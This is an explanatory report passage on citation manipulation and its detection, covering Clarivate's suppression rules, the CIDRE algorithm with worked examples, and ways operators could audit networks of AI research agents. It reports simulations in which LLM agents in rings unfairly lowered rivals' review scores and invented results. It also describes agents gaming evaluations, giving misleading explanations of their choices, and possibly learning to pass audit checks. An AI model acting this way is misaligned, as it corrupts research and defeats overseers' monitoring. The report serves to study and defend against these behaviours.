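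Claude's refusal to memorise answers supports the objection that a model trained to be honest may decline to manipulate citations. Models differed in the simulated conferences, where DeepSeek invented results in less than 1% of its papers and Qwen did so in more than half.

But agents that were honest about data did not always treat rivals fairly. DeepSeek agents in a ring lowered outsiders' scores in 75% to 80% of the cases where they had the option, compared with 12% to 20% for DeepSeek agents outside the rings. Qwen agents in a ring did so in about 30%. When Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own accepted papers, DeepSeek members still lowered outsiders' scores in 39% of cases, compared with 12% for non-members, so the group's goal cannot fully explain the effect of being assigned to a group.

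Training a model to be honest may not stop it from manipulating citations, because most citation manipulation does not require a false statement. A needless reference names a real paper, and the sentence around it may be true. An honest model could refuse to invent a source but still add an unneeded citation to a teammate's paper. To prevent this, a developer would have to train it on a more specific rule, such as citing a paper only when the argument depends on it.

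Other evidence suggests that general safety training is not enough. *PseudoBench* (2026), which tests how automated research systems contribute to pseudoscience, concludes that training models to complete tasks, follow instructions and avoid harm does not make them rigorous enough for research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a test of agents facing research-integrity dilemmas, in which 34.2% of 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output. That figure includes problems other than dishonesty, so it is not a rate of cheating.

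An agent's environment may matter more than its training, since gaming disappeared in both coding projects after the researchers redesigned the evaluation. For citations, the nearest equivalent to hidden test data would be to reward only those from agents the author cannot influence. Such agents may be hard to find if all the agents on a platform review and cite one another.

Punishment alone may not be enough. In another simulation by Li and colleagues, numerical agents chose their own allies, and the system had a 30% chance of catching a pair that helped each other twice within five rounds. It flagged about 324 pairs per run, but the overall quality of accepted papers did not recover.

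### Flooding conferences to raise acceptance rates

Agents could also help people manipulate measures other than citations. Shan, Gao and colleagues warn in a position paper, *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (May 2026), that someone could get papers accepted at a conference by flooding it with other, poor AI-written papers that are meant to be rejected. If the conference keeps its acceptance rate constant, more submissions mean more places, which the genuine papers fill.

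With a fixed acceptance rate α, N_h genuine papers and N_a fake ones, and no fake paper accepted, the rate for genuine papers becomes:

*α × (1 + N_a ÷ N_h)*

Suppose a conference about the size of NeurIPS in 2025 receives 30,000 genuine papers and accepts 25% of submissions. If someone adds 6,000 fake papers, the conference accepts 25% of 36,000, or 9,000 papers. If reviewers reject all the fakes, the acceptance rate for genuine papers rises to 30%.

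The calculation is correct, but the attacker would get only a small share of the benefit, because the higher acceptance rate applies to all 30,000 papers. Someone with ten average papers would expect three acceptances instead of 2.5. By the estimates that Shan and colleagues cite, an agent can write a paper for $2.33 and submit it for less than a dollar, so the 6,000 fakes would cost up to about $20,000, which is a lot for half an extra acceptance. An organisation with hundreds of borderline papers could gain much more.

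The attack also works only if organisers keep accepting the same percentage of papers after a flood of bad ones. NeurIPS's acceptance rate was very stable from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of 0.53 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 3.20 at AAAI and 2.84 at ICML. Even a stable rate does not prove that organisers aim for it, because the average quality of submissions may have changed little. If organisers reject obvious fakes before deciding how many papers to accept, the attacker gains nothing.

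Shan and colleagues tested whether agents could complete the submission process by having them write one paper, register an account and submit the paper to OpenReview, a platform that many AI conferences use. They then withdrew it. The test showed that agents can complete the process, but not that thousands of fakes would get through. Some conferences already have rules that make mass submission harder. According to Li and colleagues, ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 submissions, so 6,000 papers would require at least 300 names, and it requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers.

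Shan and colleagues suggest that conferences commit in advance to a range for the number of papers they accept. This would remove the incentive, though a conference might then reject good work in a strong year. Their attacker is a person using agents as tools, so the paper is not evidence that agents would choose such a scheme themselves. They also warn that agents could create webs of papers that cite one another, but report no example.

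### Whether any agent has inflated its own citations

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI agent inflating its own citation count on its own initiative. In the closest real cases, the inflated counts belong to people. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) describes papers, written by language models, that raise the citation counts of particular human authors by citing them.

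Self-citation was rare in the most relevant simulation. In *Science Utopia*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-32B play researchers who chose topics, submitted papers, reviewed one another and applied for funding. Across three simulated worlds, each with 5,000 researchers and lasting ten years, 308 of 75,661 citations (0.41%) were self-citations. The share was highest, at 0.57%, among researchers who stayed close to their earlier topics. This is probably ordinary scholarship, since they had more relevant work of their own to cite.

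The agents in this simulation had little to gain from self-citation. Funding decisions considered their proposals and publication records, but the stated criteria did not include citations. The agents also submitted real papers they had selected instead of writing their own, which may have weakened the connection between each agent's papers. The low figure therefore suggests that agents do not inflate their citations by default, but it does not show what they would do if citations were rewarded.

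The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that agents wouldn't manipulate citations, because they have had few opportunities to benefit from them. The simulation by Jin and colleagues could provide a better test. Researchers could run two versions that differ only in whether funding depends on citation counts, then compare how often agents cite themselves and their partners. An increase only in the version that rewards citations would be much stronger evidence of manipulation than any analogy with human scientists.

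## How bibliometricians detect manipulated citations

Nobody can observe how many citations a journal would have received if everyone had cited honestly, so every detection method has to estimate that number. Clarivate bases its estimate on the other journals in the same subject category. If a journal's citation pattern falls outside the category's normal range, Clarivate calls this "citation distortion" and can suppress the journal, which means withholding its impact factor for a year.

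### Clarivate's rules for self-citation

Clarivate calculates what share of the citations counted in a journal's impact factor come from the journal itself. It also ranks the journals in each category with and without self-citations, and measures how far each journal's position shifts. A journal that ranks 25th out of 100 with self-citations and 60th without them has shifted by 35 places, or 35%.

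The second figure, the shift in rank, is useful because the same share of self-citations can matter a lot in one category and little in another. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) gives both figures for every journal it suppressed for self-citation that year. At *Mechanics of Advanced Materials and Structures*, self-citations made up 52% of the counted citations and shifted the journal's rank by 13% in one of its four categories and by 29% in another. The *Lobachevskii Journal of Mathematics* had a slightly lower share, 49%, but a larger shift, 35%.

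Before 2020, Clarivate looked only for extreme outliers. It now also considers what share of a journal's own references are self-citations. Suppose a little-known journal publishes 1,000 references, 30 of them to itself, and other journals cite it only 30 times. Self-citations make up half of the citations it receives but only 3% of its references, so its authors clearly read other journals. Clarivate publishes no numerical cutoffs, which makes it harder for an editor to stay just below one but also harder for outsiders to check a decision.

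Bibliometricians can also compare a journal with itself. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a measure by Chorus and Waltman that takes the share of self-citations among citations to the journal's papers from the last two years and divides it by the same share for papers from the preceding five years. If the shares are 30% and 10%, the ratio is 3. A specialised journal should have a high share for both periods and so a ratio near 1, whereas an editor who demands references to the journal's recent articles raises only the first share. However, self-citations tend to arrive early, so a journal that isn't manipulating citations could also have a ratio somewhat above 1.

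### Clarivate's rules for stacking

To find citation stacking, Clarivate examines how much of the recipient journal's impact factor comes from the donor journal and how strongly the donor's citations concentrate on the two years that count toward the impact factor. It also looks for individual articles in the donor journal that cite the recipient almost exclusively. New journals are exempt because they have no older papers to cite.

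Clarivate suppressed two pairs of journals for citation stacking in 2025. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and 83% of its citations to that journal were to papers from the two years that the impact factor covers. *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17% of the citations for *Chemical Methodologies*, and 87% of its citations to that journal were to papers from those two years. Clarivate suppressed the donors as well as the recipients, although giving citations does not raise a donor's own impact factor.

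Comparing journals in pairs can miss larger groups. If five journals each supply 8% of another journal's citations, they supply 40% together, but none of the five looks very unusual on its own.

### How many journals lose their impact factor

In 2025 Clarivate suppressed 20 of 22,249 journals, 16 of them for self-citation (Clarivate, 2025). In 2026 it suppressed eight, as Nandita Quaderi, its editor-in-chief for Web of Science, confirmed in an interview with Zhang Nan of *China Science Daily* (2026). The total that year was 22,643 (Clarivate, 2026), so about one journal in 2,800 lost its impact factor, compared with one in 1,100 the year before.

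Clarivate suppressed 33 journals in 2020, the year it changed its self-citation analysis, then 10 in 2021 and 3 in 2022. The number rose from 4 in 2023 to 17 in 2024, when Clarivate added 7,200 journals to its reports, according to Retraction Watch (2024). Because the counts also depend on Clarivate's methods and coverage, the drop after 2020 does not show that manipulation declined. Clarivate can also publish an expression of concern about a pattern that its suppression rules do not cover. In 2018 it did so for five journals and suppressed 20 others, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2018).

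### Looking for patterns among several journals

Bibliometricians can find larger groups by searching the citation network for particular shapes. Chakraborty and colleagues searched 2,621 computer science journals for pairs, chains, triangles and denser meshes of journals that cite each other heavily, and then looked for sudden jumps in the journals' impact factors.

This approach is limited because it starts from raw citation counts. IEEE and Elsevier contributed most to the triangles and meshes, which is unsurprising because both publish many journals on related subjects. Chakraborty and colleagues also had to discard journals with few citations, leaving 428 in their network of incoming citations. This excluded many small journals, whose impact factors are the easiest to inflate.

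An earlier method by Fister and colleagues, described in *Mining the online infosphere* (2021), a survey of research on online data, linked networks of citations between papers with networks of citations and collaborations between authors. It then set a threshold for calling a group a cartel. But honest scientists in the same field also cite one another and write papers together, so a useful method has to account for how much they would normally do so.

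### CIDRE's null model

*Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2021) introduced an algorithm that makes this adjustment, called CIDRE ("citation donors and recipients"). It looks for groups of journals that exchange far more citations than expected for their fields and sizes.

Kojaku and colleagues used a database of 48,821 journals and built a separate citation network for each year from 2000 to 2019. They counted only citations to papers from the previous two years, as the impact factor does. Their null model first sorts journals into blocks with similar citation patterns, which roughly correspond to research fields. The expected number of citations from journal A to journal B is then:

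*expected citations = citations A gives × share of citations from A's field that go to B's field × B's share of the citations its field receives*

Suppose A and B belong to the same field, whose journals give 10,000 citations and receive 10,000. Of the citations they give, 8,000 stay within the field. If A gives 400 citations and B receives 200, the expected number from A to B is:

*400 × (8,000 ÷ 10,000) × (200 ÷ 10,000) = 6.4*

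The expected number of citations is higher for larger journals and for pairs of journals in fields that often cite each other, so CIDRE does not treat heavy citation as suspicious if size or subject explains it.

### CIDRE's test for excess citations

CIDRE considers the citations from A to B excessive if they meet two conditions. More than half of all A's citations to B, whatever the age of the cited papers, must go to the last two years. The number of these recent citations must also be too high for chance to explain. The null model assumes a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly w citations is:

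*P(w) = λʷ × e^(−λ) ÷ w!*

Here λ is the expected number. If A gives B 80 recent citations when 6.4 are expected, the probability of 80 or more is practically zero. If A gives another journal 18 citations when 16 are expected, the probability of 18 or more is about one in three, so CIDRE ignores them. CIDRE never uses an expected number below 1, because then a single citation between two tiny journals could look excessive.

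Testing many journal pairs also produces false alarms. At a significance level of 1%, a million honest pairs would trigger about 10,000. CIDRE uses a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter limit designed to keep false alarms to about 1% of the connections it flags. The correction works only if the null model describes honest citation well.

### Finding the group

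When a connection passes the test, CIDRE counts all of its citations as excessive, including those the null model expected. It then calculates two scores for each journal in a group:

*donor score = excessive citations given to other members ÷ all citations given*

*recipient score = excessive citations received from other members ÷ all citations received*

A journal stays in the group if at least one of its scores is 0.15 or higher. The following invented example has four journals from the same field:

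| Journal | Citations given | Citations received | Excessive citations given | Number expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 500 | 80 to B | 6.4 |
| B | 300 | 200 | 36 to C | 7.2 |
| C | 250 | 300 | 40 to D | 10 |
| D | 600 | 500 | none | – |

CIDRE starts with every journal in the group and removes those whose donor and recipient scores are both too low. It removes D first, because D's recipient score is only 40 ÷ 500 = 0.08 and its donor score is 0. C had qualified through its citations to D, which gave it a donor score of 40 ÷ 250 = 0.16. Without D, C's donor score falls to 0, and its recipient score of 36 ÷ 300 = 0.12 is too low to keep it in the group.

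A and B remain. A has a donor score of 80 ÷ 400 = 0.20, and B has a recipient score of 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40. CIDRE discards groups with fewer than 50 citations among their members. This group has 80, so it is kept, and CIDRE flags A as a donor and B as a recipient.

Raising the threshold leaves only the tighter groups. At 0.25, A would drop out, and so would B, because it would have no donor left. Kojaku and colleagues suggest that investigators with little time start with the groups that remain at the highest thresholds.

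One weakness of the null model is that it uses the observed network, including any manipulated citations. Without the 80 citations from A, the expected number from A to B would have been about 3 instead of 6.4. The difference is harmless here, but if most journals in a field traded citations, the expected numbers would rise along with the real ones, and CIDRE could miss the manipulation, just as a search for outliers misses an increase in self-citation across a whole field.

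### How CIDRE compares with Clarivate's decisions

By 2019 Clarivate and its predecessor had suspended 46 pairs of journals, 55 journals in all, for stacking. Kojaku and colleagues merged the overlapping pairs into 22 groups and checked whether CIDRE found them. They counted a match if a CIDRE group and a suspended group had at least two journals in common and the shared journals made up at least half of the CIDRE group.

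CIDRE found 12 of the 22, including 10 before the suspension. The test was not fully independent, because Kojaku and colleagues chose the 0.15 threshold after learning that every suspended recipient had received at least 15% of its citations from donors. Because nobody has a complete list of real cartels, the test also measures only how well CIDRE agrees with Clarivate's decisions.

Kojaku and colleagues ran the same test on three standard community-detection algorithms, which look for groups of densely connected journals. They found at least three times as many groups as CIDRE, but none of those groups matched a suspended group. Two of the algorithms still found no match when the researchers restricted them to small groups. Journals in the same field normally cite each other heavily, so these algorithms mostly find fields and overlook a pair of journals trading citations within one.

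Most of the groups that CIDRE missed had few internal citations in the database. In three of them, the donors had none, partly because the database sometimes fails to record references, especially from retracted papers. CIDRE missed the *Cell Transplantation* case because the database lacked two retracted papers that had supplied the citations. When Kojaku and colleagues added them, CIDRE found the group. Retracting a paper can therefore remove evidence of manipulation from the data that investigators use.

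### What else CIDRE flagged

CIDRE also flagged 159 groups that Clarivate had not suspended. In 93 of them, a single paper or author supplied more than 20% of the citations within the group. In another 19, a single paper or author received more than 20%. In another 26, the journals shared at least one editor. Kojaku and colleagues found none of these features in the remaining 21.

Some of the citations had an obvious scholarly purpose. The *Keats-Shelley Journal* published a 42-page annual bibliography, 40 pages of which were references. The bibliography gave seven other literature journals 119 citations, without which their impact factors would have been at least 57% lower. In crystallography, two journals required authors who used the program SHELXL to cite the paper describing it, which had appeared in a third journal. This requirement produced 594 citations to the paper in one year.

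Other cases are harder to explain innocently. In 2019, 52 papers in one mathematics journal cited recent articles in another journal with the same chief editor. These papers had 126 authors, 107 of whom had never cited the second journal before. A shared research interest would normally have led them to cite it in at least some of their earlier papers, though the pattern does not prove that the editor asked for the citations.

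Another group consisted of three surgery journals. Two of them required case reports to cite a reporting guideline from the third, the *International Journal of Surgery*. The guideline received 483 citations from the two journals in 2019. Without these citations, the third journal's impact factor would have been 20% lower. An earlier version from 2016 had received more than 550 citations from them in both 2017 and 2018. The new version began to count toward the impact factor just as the old one stopped.

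In March 2026 Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from these three journals and three others from the same publisher. The decision came almost five years after Kojaku and colleagues published their findings, but only a week after Retraction Watch reported on the citation requirement. Clarivate said it was concerned about the quality of the journals' content but declined to give details, so it has not confirmed that citations were the reason.

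### Checking whether references belong

CIDRE counts citations without checking whether they are relevant. A reader can see that a chemistry review does not need 55 references to a pure mathematician's work, but reading every paper would take far too long.

*Anomalous citations detection in academic networks* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents ACTION, a system designed to automate this judgement. It defines a citation as anomalous if the cited paper is not relevant to the citing one. It identifies such citations by combining the papers' content with the relationships among their authors and journals. Two techniques reduce large tables and networks to short lists of numbers, making papers easier to compare.

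However, a relationship between authors can suggest either manipulation or relevance. A citation to a former co-author may be a favour, but former co-authors also tend to work on the same subjects. Liu, Bai and colleagues report good results on three datasets they built for the purpose. Real manipulators may be harder to catch, because they can choose references that are on topic but that the paper does not need.

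Comparing a paper's text with its recorded references is much simpler and needs no judgement about relevance. Besançon and colleagues found sneaked references this way. The comparison can also reveal large errors unrelated to manipulation. In November 2025, Retraction Watch reported that the bibliometrician Lokman Meho had checked four papers in *Nature Communications*, each with more than 1,000 citations in Scopus. Fewer than 250 of the references counted for each paper actually cited it. An automated search for sudden rises in citations could have flagged all four papers' authors, although they had not caused the errors.

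Bibliometricians can also classify the citing papers instead of the individual citations, as Barnett's team did when it used BERT to look for paper-mill products. Xu reports that flagged papers supplied 57% of the citations to *Molecular Cancer* in the team's data. This method can find citations that a mill has spread over many customers, even if no two journals have an unusual connection. But it would count a reasonable reference as suspect if the citing paper was flagged.

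### Screening authors

Journal-level methods can miss manipulation that benefits one person. In a comment on Retraction Watch, Alexander Magazinov wrote that he had warned *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* in 2024 about an individual who had received at least 809 citations from six of its articles, an average of about 135 per article. If the cited papers appeared in many journals, none of those journals would stand out. Counting citations per citing paper, as Docampo did for mathematicians, would reveal the pattern.

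In 2023, Clarivate left mathematics out of its list of highly cited scientists and also excluded more than 1,000 individual researchers over concerns about citation gaming and extremely high publication output. Leaving out all of mathematics avoided accusing individuals, but it also denied recognition to honest mathematicians. Excluding individuals is fairer only if the screening is accurate.

CIDRE could in principle analyse authors instead of journals, but Kojaku and colleagues warn that the network would be much larger and that someone would still have to inspect the flagged groups by hand. They did this for 184 groups of journals, which meant searching for the editorial boards of 641 journals. Doing the same for authors would mean checking far more people, many of whom share a name with someone else.

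### What happens after a journal loses its impact factor

A suppressed journal remains in Web of Science, and its earlier impact factors stay visible. Its publisher can appeal, but Clarivate accepts only arguments based on data. Clarivate can also put a journal on hold, as it did with the surgery journals, and stop indexing its new papers while it reviews the journal's quality. It eventually removes about 85% of journals on hold from the database.

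Suppression seems to end the exchange that Clarivate noticed. CIDRE had flagged seven of the suppressed groups in several years before their suppression, but it flagged none of the groups more than a year afterwards. Kojaku and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the journals stopped. The journals may instead have reduced their citations to just below the threshold or found new partners. A donor that changed partners would no longer match its old group, because a match required at least two of the same journals.

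One journal's record suggests that citations may shift in this way. *JCR Suppression Lists 2019-2007* includes the *Journal of Low Frequency Noise, Vibration and Active Control* for self-citation in 2018. In the 2019 data, CIDRE flagged the journal as a donor of 160 citations to another journal, *Thermal Science*. Of these, 74 went to one author, mostly from a special issue that author had edited. The change could be a coincidence, and it benefited the author more obviously than the journal, which had lost its impact factor.

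Riaz Agha, the surgeon who founded the surgery journals, launched a separate publishing house called Premier Science in about 2024 and moved his reporting guidelines there. The surgery journals still required authors to cite the guidelines, so the citations went to Premier Science, according to Retraction Watch (2026). One guideline on the use of AI received about 2,300 citations in Google Scholar, nearly all from the surgery journals.

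Nobody had yet penalised the journals, but the move would have made the pattern harder to catch, because Clarivate's stacking rule exempts new journals. Wolters Kluwer, which now owns the surgery journals, said the journals had asked authors to cite every guideline they used, whoever wrote it. The publisher dropped the requirement in 2026. Agha did not respond to requests for comment. Meho, who helped analyse the case, expects the effects on impact factors to last for some time and warns that editors can influence citations without a formal rule.

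### Why a flag does not prove intent

Publishers often dispute Clarivate's decisions. The head of the company behind *Chemical Methodologies* said *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* cited the journal because of "genuine scientific overlap" and denied any connection with *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*. Wiley, which publishes *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*, said it had investigated and found no integrity problems. Clarivate's figures aren't enough to determine who is right, because either a shared subject or an arrangement could account for 17% of a recipient's citations.

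Journals in small fields are particularly likely to be falsely suspected of manipulation. When Clarivate suppressed three economic history journals in 2018, Phil Davis argued in The Scholarly Kitchen that the decision reflected Clarivate's methods more than any manipulation. In a field with only a few journals, removing one bibliography or review can change the ranking.

Clarivate, like its predecessor, makes no claim about motives, and its representative wrote in a reply to Retraction Watch's *Truly devastating* (2023) that suppression is not a punishment. Kojaku and colleagues call their groups "anomalous", list ordinary causes such as geographical proximity, and say that CIDRE should not replace expert judgement. This caution is easily lost when others repeat the results. *Mining the online infosphere* describes the groups from 2019 as "malicious", a conclusion Kojaku and colleagues had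 declined to draw.

Losing an impact factor can still harm a journal and the scientists who publish in it, even if Clarivate does not intend it as a punishment. Subtracting the distorted citations would be milder. Clarivate already does this with citations to and from retracted papers. That change affected 1% of journals in 2025, and none of them lost their impact factor because of it. For stacking, Clarivate would have to decide which citations to remove. That would be easy for the *Keats-Shelley Journal* bibliography, because all 119 citations came from one article. It would be much harder for *Laser Physics*, which cited *Laser Physics Letters* 1,984 times in 2011, because no single paper or author accounted for more than 8% of those citations.

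## Which detection methods work on automated research pipelines

Bibliometricians designed their detection methods for human authors. The methods rely on five assumptions: authors have stable identities, they choose references independently, a citing paper takes a lot of work to produce, a field's history provides a baseline, and manipulation builds up over years. AI research agents can violate all five. But some methods rely on only one or two of these assumptions, and whoever operates a network of agents has records and controls that bibliometricians lack.

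### Testing the five assumptions

Any measure of self-citation depends on knowing who wrote what. Alam's tool lets users exclude papers published before their career began, because databases sometimes accidentally merge two people with the same name. On an agent platform that doesn't enforce stable identities, an operator can deliberately create new ones and run the same model behind all of them.

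Statistical tests such as CIDRE's assume that honest citations are independent, meaning that one citation from A to B does not make another more likely. Agents that share a model badly violate this assumption. In the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, each model ranked papers almost the same way across all 120 prompts. Different models agreed much less about which agent-written papers to cite, so the problem is smaller if the agents run on different models.

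Because citing papers take effort to write, human manipulators pack many references into a few of them, which makes those papers conspicuous. An agent can produce papers with little effort, so it can spread 100 planted references over 100 of them. Some journals already show a milder version of this pattern. *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared pairs of journals that had excessive citations with similar pairs that did not. A typical citing paper cited the recipient journal 1.98 times in the first group and 1.28 times in the second. The excess came from "many papers each citing a little too often", not from a few with enormous reference lists.

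A new network also has no citation history. Kojaku and colleagues used 20 years of citations to sort journals into fields, and even that much data is not enough to determine the boundaries between fields. When Mohasel Arjomandi repeated the sorting on a single network, the number of fields ranged from 2,131 to 2,912.

The assumption about time is the easiest to replace. Clarivate uses annual data, but agents in ASCollab complete 40 rounds in one run and could finish trading citations before a second year of data existed. An operator can count citations by round instead. Short runs also make it practical to repeat an experiment.

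### Verdicts on the methods

Nobody appears to have tested these methods on a network of agents with known manipulation, so the verdicts below are predictions based on how each method works.

| Method | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a paper's text with its recorded references | Transfers | It requires no assumption about the authors |
| Finding references that authors added during review | Transfers | The platform can store every version |
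| Measuring or discounting self-citation | Transfers with changes | The platform must know which agents belong together |
| Measuring the share of citations from one donor | Transfers with changes | Small networks need different cut-offs |
| CIDRE | Transfers with changes | Its null model must allow for shared preferences |
| Comparing citations with readership | Transfers with changes | Logs can replace download counts, but agents can open papers they don't need |
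| Judging the purpose of each citation | Transfers with changes | Agents can write a plausible sentence around any reference |
| Counting citations per citing paper | Fails | Agents can spread references over many cheap papers |
| Searching for tight circles of authors | Fails if agents share a model | Copies may cite the same work without trading citations |
| Recognising the style of paper mills | Fails | Honest papers are machine-written too |
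| Comparing a recipient with its own past | Fails in new networks | There is no past to compare |

Comparing text with records should work best because it does not depend on anyone's habits, but it misses needless references that the text mentions.

Spanakis and colleagues searched for tight citation circles by comparing authors in low-impact journals with authors in high-impact journals. If every agent runs on one model, there may be no group of independent agents to compare against.

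*Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi, 2026) ranks suspected citation cartels by the purpose of their citations as well as their density, because honest research communities also cite each other heavily. A language model labelled 205,897 citations by purpose, such as using a method or merely acknowledging a work, and a smaller model learned to label about two million. The most suspicious group in the ranking had 254 times as many internal citations as expected, and 64% of them were superficial. The ranking helps an auditor decide where to look, but it would be less useful against an agent that had learned to present needless references as important sources.

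CIDRE needs complete citation data as well as a new null model. It had matched just over half of Clarivate's earlier suspensions, but when Mohasel Arjomandi ran it on open citation data, it found none of 15 more recent donor-recipient pairs. Some donor journals' publishers do not supply reference lists to the open database. An agent network would not have this problem, because its operator can record every reference.

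Two of the pairs had good data, but CIDRE missed them because the donors were large. *Optik* supplied most of the citations to the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*, which had a recipient score of 0.83. These citations were such a small part of *Optik*'s output that its donor score was only 0.057, below the 0.15 threshold. CIDRE therefore removed *Optik*, and the recipient's score dropped to zero. Lowering the threshold for donors did not help, because it joined unrelated journals into groups of up to 3,056.

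Mohasel Arjomandi then ignored the donor score and flagged any journal that received at least 50 excessive citations, if these made up at least 15% of its total. This rule flagged 10 of 28 journals that Clarivate had listed for stacking, about five times the rate among journals of similar size. A simpler rule, which required one donor to supply at least 50 citations and 15% of the total, flagged 7 of the 28, but the difference could be due to chance. In a test on later listings, the new method flagged only one of six journals before they were listed.

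A check that looks only for unusual donors could easily miss manipulation in an agent network too. An agent that writes thousands of papers can give a partner most of its citations while using only a tiny share of its own references. An operator should therefore check where each recipient's citations come from, even if no donor looks unusual.

### An example with 16 agents

Suppose each of ASCollab's 16 agents wrote 20 of the 320 accepted papers, and each paper cited five papers by other agents in the network. That makes 1,600 citations. Each of the 16 agents can cite 15 others, so there are 240 directed pairs:

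*expected citations per pair = 1,600 ÷ 240 = 6.7*

If the citations are independent, the number for each pair follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of 13 or more is 1.9%, and the probability of 14 or more is 0.87%. At the 1% level, the cut-off is therefore 14 citations. Even if nobody trades citations, some pairs will reach it by chance:

*240 × 0.0087 = 2.1 false flags*

Now suppose that two agents work on topics the shared model favours and together receive a quarter of all citations. This is close to the concentration that Alemohammad and colleagues measured. Each favoured agent receives 200 citations, or 13.3 on average from each of the other 15. The remaining agents receive 5.7 from each. The chance of reaching the cut-off is now 46.4% for the 30 pairs with a favoured recipient and 0.24% for the other 210:

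*30 × 0.464 + 210 × 0.0024 = 14.4 false flags*

The number of false flags rises from about 2 to about 14, even though no agent has returned a favour or has information about which agents are popular.

A stricter cut-off only partly solves this. With the correction for multiple tests that CIDRE uses, a single unusual pair would need 20 citations to be flagged. Independent choices would then almost never produce a false flag, but the two favoured agents would still produce about 1.6, because the correction does not change the expected number of citations, which is wrong for their pairs.

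CIDRE's null model allows for popular recipients, so it would raise the expected number for the two favoured agents to about 13 and the cut-off to about 24. But it would not help if the 16 agents formed eight pairs with related topics, and the agents in each pair cited each other twice as often as average. All agents would then be equally popular, so the cut-off would stay at 14, and about 7 of the 16 links within these pairs would reach it. Among journals, CIDRE accounts for related topics by estimating fields, but 16 agents are too few to estimate fields reliably.

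The test can also miss real manipulation. If agent A adds one needless reference to agent B in every third paper, the expected number from A to B doubles to 13.3, but the actual number is still below 14 more than half the time. CIDRE's published settings would miss even more, because they discard groups with fewer than 50 citations between members. They would discard two agents that each cited the other 20 times, for a total of 40.

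### Checking what an agent read

Bibliometricians normally see only the finished reference list. The operator of an automated research pipeline can also record what each search returned, which papers the agent opened and when it added each reference. ASCollab's archive keeps the text, code, reviews and references of accepted papers, and Liu and colleagues measured how often each agent used its search and other tools.

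*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) separates papers that appeared in an agent's search results from papers the agent tried to inspect. If an agent cites a partner's paper that appeared in none of its searches, an operator should ask where the reference came from. It may have come from an ordinary source, such as the agent's notes or a collaborator's message.

A reference to an unopened paper is weaker evidence of manipulation, because agents cite unopened papers even when they aren't rewarded for it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that write research reports. One of them, GPT Luna 5.6 with web search, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Comparing an agent with itself would be more informative, for example by checking whether it skips reading more often when it cites one particular partner. An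 agent could learn to pass this check by opening every paper before citing it, which would take little extra work.

The operator has to decide what to log before the run. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, the saved records omitted some search results and kept only excerpts of others, so the researchers could follow the agent's actions but not reconstruct everything it had read. Even complete logs can take a long time to interpret. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes evaluators who spent hours tracing one system's code and logs to find out what it had actually optimised. It recommends structured records that connect each claim to its sources, so that checking research takes far less work than producing it.

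Software can do some of this checking. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes audit agents that can search a project's files but cannot edit them or rerun the research. In another configuration, the agents can run new analyses, but they save the results in a separate directory and cannot alter the original files. Both configurations check research findings, and using them to look for traded citations is only a possibility so far.

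### Repeating a choice with the authors hidden

An operator can show an agent the same candidate papers again without the authors' names. If the agent stops citing its usual partner, the name probably influenced the original choice.

Researchers have tested this kind of check on language models, though not on agents that trade citations. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, had eight models recommend one of ten papers for each of 250 questions. They swapped the authors, venues and citation counts of prominent and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The models recommended a different paper in 39.2% of comparisons.

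Asking an agent why it cited a paper is a poor substitute for a rerun, because its stated reason can be misleading. When Jinadu and colleagues told models to ignore prestige, the models mentioned it much less in their explanations, but their choices changed by a smaller amount.

The same approach works for narrower questions. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) varied only the authors' gender in otherwise identical references. *Prestige over merit* (2025) tested an AI reviewer and found that revealing the authors' identities lowered the rate at which it recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rejection rate. An operator could test in the same way whether a reviewing agent favours its partners.

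A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the operator also needs to rerun the original prompt. Alemohammad and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini and found a correlation of 0.97 between its preferences in repeated runs. That figure comes from many prompts, so a single changed reference would still prove very little.

### A baseline from the same candidate papers

Reruns can also replace the missing history. Suppose a search showed agent A 30 papers, of which B wrote six, and A cited ten of the 30. If A had chosen at random, B would have received two citations on average:

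*10 × 6 ÷ 30 = 2*

Adding up these figures for all of A's papers gives an expected number that reflects what A actually saw. Alemohammad and colleagues used this kind of baseline to measure models' preferences. To find traded citations, an operator would have to subtract those preferences as well, and could do so by having other copies of the model choose from the same papers with the authors hidden:

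*excess = citations from A to B − average number from copies that cannot see the authors*

Suppose A cites B 27 times, while random choice would produce 7 citations and the copies produce 13 on average. The model's general preferences account for 6 of the 20 extra citations, and the other 14 depend on something the copies did not have, such as B's name or A's notes about B. The shared model makes ordinary citation data hard to interpret, but it also makes the copies a good comparison group for the operator.

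The 14 citations could still be legitimate, because A may have used B's earlier results successfully and have good reason to trust them. The method can also miss manipulation if A writes search queries that mostly return B's papers, because the copies would then choose from a biased selection. The operator would need to examine the queries too.

Hiding names is not enough if the copies recognise B's writing style. Paraphrasing all the candidate papers could reveal whether they do. If a preference for B then disappeared, B's style would be the likely cause of that preference, since paraphrasing hardly affected GPT-5 mini's preferences based on content.

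### Removing one agent

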